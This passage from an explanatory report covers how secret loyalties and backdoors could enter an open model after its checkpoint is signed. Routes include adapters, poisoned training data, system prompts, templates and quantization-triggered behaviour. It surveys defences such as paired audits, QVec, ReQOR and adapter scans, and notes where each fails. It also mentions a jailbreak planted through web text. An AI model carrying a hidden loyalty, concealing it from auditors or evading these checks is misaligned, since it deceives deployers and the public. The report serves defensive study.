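When a developer keeps no such records or doesn't publish them, outsiders have a hard time proving which model was the teacher. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on answers from its model Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and says AI developers routinely distill their own models.

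In September the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI also accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and others of distilling American models (Moon, 2026, *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*). Their joint statement dated the practice to at least 2024.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. A spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Some outside experts pointed to a lack of evidence when US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Beijing complained that month that American companies were training on the output of Chinese models.

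Both sides could be partly right, because the available evidence can't settle the dispute. Anthropic's logs can show that certain accounts collected many answers, but not what the people behind them did with those answers. The accused companies' weights wouldn't help, since a student's weights need not resemble its teacher's. Similar answers are weak evidence too, because a model could pick up another company's phrasing from web pages without being distilled from that company's models. DeepSeek writes in *DeepSeek-R1* that the web pages it collected to train its base model contained many answers by OpenAI's models, and that it did not include them on purpose.

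Collecting training samples is also easy to disguise. DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on about 800,000 samples. Collecting that many through 24,000 accounts would take about 34 questions per account, fewer than many people ask a chatbot in a week.

An accused company could defend itself with the same kind of records that Millbrook would keep. It would commit to its training text, attest the training run and let a neutral auditor read the text. The auditor might still miss paraphrased answers, and a company can't produce such records for a model it has already trained.

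## Whether a loyalty could be inserted after attestation

Suppose the agency's procurement staff now use Heron every day. Millbrook quantized it to 4 bits, an adapter gives it the house style, a software company built the application around it, and a hosting firm runs the server. The agency has traced the weights back to the checkpoint that Northlake signed. Could someone have given the model a secret loyalty, perhaps to a foreign supplier, after Northlake signed the checkpoint?

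Inserting a loyalty after attestation is technically possible. Lamerton and Roger used LoRA adapters to give finished open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights a hidden preference for one politician. The agency already adds an adapter to Heron, so a loyalty could be inserted there without changing the signed files. Whether the agency would notice depends on who made the change and what they altered.

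### Who can change the model

| Party | What it can change after the signing |
|---|---|
| Northlake's staff | Files on the download site, later updates |
| Millbrook, the quantizer | Weights, calibration file and chat template in the GGUF file |
| The adapter's author | The adapter's weights and the examples it learns from |
| The integrator, which built the application | The choice of adapters, the instructions before each question, the documents that go with it |
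| The host | Anything on the server, including its software and settings |

Banerjee and Aarne consider hostile states the most likely attackers and employees with legitimate access moderately likely ones. The two groups overlap, because intelligence services recruit employees. Banerjee and Aarne think criminals are unlikely to bother, since ransomware and theft pay better. Their report is about companies that build the most advanced models. The smaller firms in the table probably have weaker security, and an attacker has to get into only one of them.

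Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a note from a research organisation, describes three levels of protection. Under Plan A, an AI company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from replacing the deployed weights or prompt. Plan B leaves out the data record, and Plan C is the audit alone. Forethought suspects that the leading companies are at Plan C, where the easiest way to deploy a secretly loyal model is probably to swap it in after the audit. Better auditing can't prevent that swap, and the agency has the same problem if its host can replace an adapter while the server is running.

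### Changed recipes, bad ingredients and altered templates

Millbrook might depart from its published recipe, for example by fine-tuning Heron to favour the supplier before quantizing it. Rebuilding the model from the recipe reveals this, and so does attested hardware if somebody has read the program it measured.

Millbrook might also follow its recipe exactly but use an ingredient that someone had already tampered with, such as the calibration file, one parent of a merge, an adapter's training data, or Heron itself. A rebuild with the same ingredient would match, so the agency has to examine the ingredients and test the result.

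Someone could also insert a loyalty without changing the weights. *Secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on how such models might come about, lists the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, as one place to plant it. The chat template is another. In either case, every tensor would still match its rebuild, and an enclave that hashed only the weights would report the correct hash.

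The agency can compare the template in Millbrook's file with Northlake's, which an OpenSSF signature covers. This isn't quite enough, because many serving programs let the operator substitute another template at start-up. A better check is to log the exact text that reaches the model in a few hundred conversations and compare it with what the approved template and instructions should produce. This takes very little effort, and a person can read any difference.

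A bad ingredient is the hardest of these to find, and most of the recent research on defences is about it.

### Models that change when quantized

Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* that models could pass targeted checks at full precision and then mistranslate key terms or shift their political stance after quantization. Many full-precision parents can round to the same quantized file, so testing one parent does not establish how the file behaves.

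They measured stance with a separate program that scored the full-precision and quantized versions' summaries of the same political texts from left to right. The largest difference was 0.33 on a scale of 0 to 1. The program can't establish what a neutral summary would be, but much of its bias should cancel out because it scored both versions. The agency could run a similar comparison on Heron with texts about its suppliers. A difference wouldn't prove tampering, since Kaya found that ordinary rounding also changes behaviour.

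A drop in quality scores may also be a warning sign. When Dardini and colleagues quantized the altered translation models to 8 bits, the models lost about 6 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality. Quantizing to 8 bits normally lowers quality by almost nothing, so a buyer with strict acceptance limits might have noticed the drop.

Another defence is to use a format that the attacker didn't expect. A different 4-bit format cut the share of corrupted terms from 86% to about 5% with one translation model, but only from 84% to 46% with another model. Dardini and colleagues distinguish an outsider, who can only guess which format a buyer will use, from an insider at a vendor or integrator, who knows. Millbrook chooses the format, so the agency would have to do its own quantization to benefit from this defence.

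### Comparing an adapter at two precisions

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, found the same problem with adapters, which can behave well on a full-precision base and make different decisions once someone quantizes it. They also designed a test, the cross-precision paired audit. Suppose the agency has an adapter that sorts complaints about suppliers into "serious" and "minor":

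1. The agency collects complaints whose correct label it knows and groups them by that label.
2. It runs the adapter on the full-precision Heron and on the 4-bit version that it will deploy.
3. In each group, it counts the complaints that the adapter got right at full precision and wrong at 4 bits, and divides by the size of the group.
4. It rejects the adapter if the result exceeds a set tolerance in any group.
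5. It repeats the audit whenever the configuration changes.

If 9 of 60 serious complaints go from right to wrong, the result is 15%. Complaints that go from wrong to right don't lower this figure, so improvements can't hide the new errors.

Li and colleagues tested the audit on adapters for content moderation, financial sentiment and function calling (choosing which program a model should run), each with five quantization methods, for 15 combinations. The audit rejected the tampered adapter in every run for 14 combinations and in 99% of runs for the other. It wrongly rejected the honest adapter in 4% of runs for one combination, 1% for another, and none for the remaining 13.

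These figures depend on the tolerances, which were 12.5% for moderation and 50% for the other two tasks. A change that affected 40% of a group of financial texts would therefore have passed. The limit for the financial adapter probably had to be loose, because the honest version had already lost much of its accuracy under two of the methods.

A loyalty to one supplier would be harder to catch. If only 3 of the 60 serious complaints concern that supplier, getting all three wrong amounts to 5% of the group, well within even the stricter tolerance. The agency could make a separate group for each supplier, but it would have to think of the right grouping. The house-style adapter writes reports, which have no correct answers to count, so someone would have to read and compare the two versions' reports, perhaps with another model's help.

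The audit also requires the full-precision Heron. If Northlake keeps those weights secret, the two sides could run the comparison in an attested enclave.

### Repairing a quantized model

If the comparison shows a difference that the agency can't explain, the agency could discard the quantized file or try to make it behave like the full-precision model again.

Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, propose a method called QVec. QVec first moves each weight W slightly away from its rounded value Q(W),

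W′ = W − α(Q(W) − W)

and then quantizes W′. With a scale of 0.1, a weight of 0.34 rounds down to 0.3, a shift of −0.04. If α is 0.5, QVec raises the weight to 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. A weight of 0.31 becomes 0.315 and still rounds to 0.3. QVec therefore changes only the weights that were close to the edge of their range. If rounding errors are spread evenly, that is about a third of them at α = 0.5, so the method can cost some accuracy.

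QVec removed an implanted behaviour that made Gemma-2B, a small Google model, insert a chosen keyword in its answers. At 8 bits, the keyword appeared in 93% of answers before QVec was applied and 0.07% afterwards, the same as at full precision. QVec was less successful in one 4-bit format against a behaviour that made the model refuse harmless requests, cutting refusals from 61% to 10%, compared with 2.4% at full precision. In one test on an image-recognition model, no value of α kept enough accuracy, so QVec left the model unchanged.

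Seo, Park and Park (2026), in *ReQOR*, correct the model's calculations instead of its weights. They run harmless prompts through the quantized model. At each matrix calculation they feed the same input z to the full-precision version, f_F, and the quantized version, f_Q, and record the difference between the outputs. Over many prompts, the differences point mostly in a few directions, and ReQOR restores the full-precision result along those:

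repaired output = f_Q(z) + (f_F(z) − f_Q(z))P

where P is a matrix that keeps the chosen directions and discards the rest. Suppose a calculation should give (1.00, 0.50) and the quantized version gives (0.80, 0.49). If errors in the first number are consistently the largest, ReQOR restores that number and leaves the other, for (1.00, 0.49). The correction takes the form of a small adapter. With 32 directions, it adds about 3.2% to the model's memory.

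Seo and colleagues compared ReQOR with other defences on three models. They ran nine tests per model, combining three ways of tampering with three behaviours: inserting chosen content, refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. The table gives the highest rate of bad behaviour left in any of the nine tests, and the range of changes in MMLU accuracy across the three models.

| Defence | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU, points |
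|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 100% | 95% | |
| Random noise, smaller | 33% | 43% | 7% | +1.1 to +2.7 |
| Random noise, larger | 4% | 6% | 1% | −2.7 to +0.7 |
| FlipGuard | 23% | 33% | 19% | −2.9 to −0.4 |
| QuantGuard | 4% | 63% | 1% | −0.3 to +1.4 |
| QVec | 4% | 6% | 2% | −11.4 to −4.9 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 4% | 2% | 1% | +0.9 to +3.2 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 6% | 10% | 3% | +0.6 to +2.3 |

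Adding random noise to the weights before quantizing works well if the amount is right, but a defender who doesn't know what was planted can't easily tell how much to add, and the smaller amount left up to 43% of the bad behaviour. FlipGuard, QVec and the noise method all choose their settings by measuring how well they suppress the attack, which the agency couldn't do. QuantGuard doesn't need that information, but it failed badly in one of the nine tests on Gemma. ReQOR had no failure of that size, and Seo and colleagues report that it also held up against a different type of tampering that defeated most of the other methods. The models in the table have 2 to 3 billion weights, so ReQOR's performance on a model of Heron's size is unknown.

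These methods treat the full-precision model as the standard of good behaviour, so if Heron already had a loyalty when Northlake signed it, ReQOR would restore that loyalty. Yang and colleagues say that QVec doesn't remove backdoors that are active at full precision or help when the quantization software is malicious. Rebuilding with a clean copy of the software covers the second case.

Repairing a model also creates a new one, which needs its own records. The quantized file QVec produces won't match one rebuilt with the ordinary recipe, so the manifest has to include α. ReQOR's correction belongs in the record of the deployed configuration, like any other adapter.

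### Scanning and cleaning adapters

A public hub can't run a paired audit on thousands of adapters. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) looks for signs of tampering in the adapter's weights, without running the model.

Their program calculates five numbers from the adapter's weight changes to each of four matrices in one layer: the overall size of the change, its largest singular value, that value's share of the total, how evenly the other singular values are spread, and the number of extreme entries. A simple statistical classifier turns these 20 numbers into a score.

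A separate classifier was trained for each of three small model families, on 400 honest and 100 tampered adapters. Each one then correctly sorted 50 new honest adapters and 50 new tampered ones. With only 50 tampered adapters in each test, the true rate of missed ones could still be about 6% in any one family.

The tampered adapters were easy cases, though. Each had a rare word or a stock phrase as its trigger, and nobody had tried to disguise them. The method assumes that a simple link between trigger and response dominates the weight changes. A loyalty that affects many kinds of answers might look more like ordinary training. Li and colleagues measured similar statistics on their own adapters and found that tampering hardly changed them. The largest singular value, for example, was 13.15 in both the honest and the tampered moderation adapter. The scan may be a useful first filter for a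 hub, but adapters that pass it should still be tested. The scan would also be expensive for Heron, since someone would first have to train several hundred example adapters.

If an adapter fails a test, the agency might want to clean it. Li and colleagues tried three ways, with these shares of targeted inputs still getting the wrong decision, averaged over the five quantization methods:

| Treatment | Moderation | Finance | Function calling |
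|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 99% | 94% |
| Adapter at three-quarters strength | 19% | 68% | 23% |
| Adapter at half strength | 10% | 30% | 0.2% |
| Smallest 30% of the weights removed | 68% | 99% | 93% |
| Retraining on the quantized base | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

Retraining used at most 256 trusted examples and reduced each adapter's error rate to about that of the honest adapter. Running the adapters at half strength worked almost as well for function calling but reduced the financial adapter's accuracy by 22 points. Merging the adapter into the base model before quantizing didn't reliably help either. After merging and quantizing, the tampered decisions appeared in 1.6% to 98.4% of cases, depending on the task and method.

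A behaviour may survive a clean-up even if it rarely appears afterwards. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, Fu and Gao (2026) studied methods that find the main direction in which an adapter responds to a trigger and delete it from the weights. These methods took under five seconds and cut the bad behaviour from 60% to zero. But after Fu and Gao trained the cleaned adapters for one pass on five malicious examples, the behaviour returned in 92% to 100% of cases with the standard methods.

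They designed a more thorough method, which deletes six directions on both sides of the adapter and replaces them with directions from an honest adapter. With this method, the rate was zero after one pass of retraining and 25% to 43% after two. The two-pass figure may not show that the behaviour survived the cleaning, because two passes over the same examples also planted it in a clean model. A cleaned adapter is dangerous mainly if someone hostile can train it again. The agency has the 5,000 reports that its house-style adapter was trained on, so it would do better to discard a suspect adapter and have another firm train a new one.

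Li and colleagues cite research in which merging carried a hidden behaviour from one adapter into others. If the agency uses a merged model, it should test each parent separately to learn which to leave out, and then test the merged model, because merging can weaken or strengthen a parent's behaviour.

### How rich could a loyalty be?

Banerjee and Aarne place hidden behaviours on a spectrum. Systematic bias is at the simple end, such as a model that speaks well of the supplier's country in every conversation. Evaluators can find it by asking many questions on the subject, though they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. Backdoors come next, and a certain phrase in a tender might trigger one. A sophisticated secret loyalty is at the far end, in which the model decides for itself when it can help the supplier and hides that it is doing so.

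Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, by Kwon and colleagues, uses two scales instead of one. The first runs from a narrow trigger to a continuous reading of the situation, and the second from a single fixed action to whatever the model judges best. The agenda proposes building test models across this space, testing existing defences against them, and looking for ways to detect and remove loyalties. Its other questions are which attacks are feasible and whether backdoors survive the training that companies use to make safety classifiers.

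The changes to quantized models described above were relatively simple. They produced a shift in stance, a swapped word, a refusal or a wrong label. Lamerton and Roger's adapters went further by making models respond to the kind of conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The models acted on the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations where they were supposed to, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the triggering condition. An instruction in the system prompt could be as subtle as the model can follow, but anyone who reads the prompt will see it unless it is disguised.

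Banerjee and Aarne think attackers will mainly use poisoned training data. Outsiders can plant text on public websites and in code repositories. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator did this to DeepSeek-R1, which let users get around its safety rules. But outsiders can't control whether a company's filters keep their text or what a model learns from it. Insiders can add examples in the later stages of training, where they can see the filters and companies probably check less carefully. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about direct changes to the weights, because crude ones leave obvious marks such as zeros or a sudden loss of quality. They do worry about someone replacing the whole model, and recommend signed checkpoints as the defence.

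This reasoning applies to Millbrook as much as to Northlake, because adapter training is a late stage of training, done at a smaller company, and the signature on Heron doesn't cover it. Checking the data is more promising at Millbrook than at Northlake because there is so little of it. Lamerton and Roger had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate 100 random training conversations for signs of trouble. It picked out planted conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, though with more false alarms. The agency's 5,000 reports are few enough for a model to rate them all.

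Filtering training data works only on data that looks suspicious. A teacher model can pass on a trait through unrelated text. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which a filter missed planted examples even though its instructions described the attack exactly.

### Are current models capable of it?

In early 2026, Banerjee and Aarne judged that current models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker, but might soon gain them. In November 2026, the evaluation group METR reported that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. So lack of agency is no longer a good reason to rule out a sophisticated loyalty in the strongest models.

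Banerjee's follow-up essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, breaks the claim into three conditions. The model has to learn the intended loyalty without side effects that give it away, which Banerjee considers already possible or nearly so. It also has to be capable enough, and placed well enough, to do serious damage. Banerjee sets that threshold at automating AI research, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty on to its successors. AI already does a growing share of this research. Banerjee also mentions superhuman persuasion but calls it speculative, though in June 2026 researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters.

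Concealment is the least certain condition. A company can read a model's written reasoning and cut off its unmonitored channels, which nobody can do to a human spy. No published experiment described here has shown a model that pursues a broad loyalty using its own judgement and keeps it hidden under close inspection. The evidence therefore still supports Banerjee and Aarne's claim that this has not been demonstrated, but it no longer supports their reason for expecting no such demonstration.

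The agency's own Heron, a 4-bit model that runs on a workstation, is much weaker than the leading systems, and staff use it mostly to draft text. A narrow loyalty or simple bias is therefore a more realistic danger than scheming. Either could still do harm, for example by making the model rank one supplier slightly higher in every comparison.

Kwon and colleagues describe a widely used model that looked up one particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The example includes no evidence that anyone caused this on purpose, so it may not be a secret loyalty, but it shows that a bias toward one person can reach the public in a finished product.

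### What auditors can find by asking

Lamerton and Roger gave auditors different amounts of information and five ways of drawing out the loyalty, such as asking about it directly or writing the start of the model's answer. Neither the auditors who knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty nor those who knew the condition that triggered it found anything. With 30 attempts for each model, method and level of knowledge, a true success rate of a few per cent could have gone unseen.

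Knowing whom the model favoured helped detection a little. Direct questions then revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models, but in zero or 3% on models whose training data contained far more harmless conversations.

Banerjee argues that defenders have an advantage here because they can list the people a model might serve. The essay estimates that there are about 25 high-priority candidates, including senior officials in hostile states and AI company leaders, or 500 to 2,000 if every insider with access to training counts. At 30 questions each, 25 names mean 750 answers to read, and 2,000 names mean 60,000. The agency could manage the shorter list and add its main suppliers. Thirty questions per name would probably expose a loyalty at the 10% rate but might not at the lower rates.

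The essay also suggests having models from different companies check one another's work, since one attacker is unlikely to have compromised all of them. If the models have been modified, the agency should first check their ancestry, because two models from different publishers may be merges that share a parent, or students of the same teacher, and could have the same hidden flaw.

*Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with the weights and the training data found it, but a team that could only question the model did not. An agency that holds an open model's weights is better placed to find an inserted loyalty than one that rents access to a closed model, but it also needs the adapter's training data.

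### Who should do the testing?

The agency asking for checks is part of the government, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that a model might favour someone inside the government. The bodies that could test models for the US government, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have strong reasons to look for loyalty to China or to an AI company, but much less reason to look for loyalty to their own leaders.

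AI companies also depend on the executive branch. It buys their products, and in 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four companies. It also controls export licences for chips, antitrust enforcement and security approvals. The commentary argues that no official would have to ask for a loyal model, because companies learn to anticipate what a regulator wants. It cites the Biden administration's efforts to get social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic as a precedent for direct pressure. Lower courts found these efforts probably unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

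The commentary proposes that Congress assign testing to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a new body with similar independence. The tester would have legal authority to test the models that the government uses, including commercial ones, and would publish results where possible. Until then, nonprofits could start testing commercial models, which congressional offices already use. Companies might welcome outside testing because a history of it would give them a reason to refuse an official who wanted a loyalty built in.

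The conflict of interest is real, and the argument is stronger for modified models than for the commercial products the commentary mostly discusses. An agency that commissions its own adapter, writes its own system prompt and runs its own server controls every step after the signed checkpoint. A dishonest official at such an agency could insert a loyalty without the AI company's cooperation, and tests of the company's standard product wouldn't reveal it. An outside evaluator would need staff cleared for classified systems and the right to test the deployed configuration, including its adapters and prompt.

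A body that answers to Congress would have political masters too, and Banerjee and Aarne warn that assessments of bias easily become politicized. Publishing the test questions and methods would let people outside both branches check the work, but it would also help anyone who wanted to train a model to pass. The commentary also expects that regular testing would let a company say truthfully that nobody could insert a backdoor undetected. Lamerton and Roger's results don't support that claim if the evaluator can only ask the model questions, so the law would have to give the evaluator access to weights and training data.
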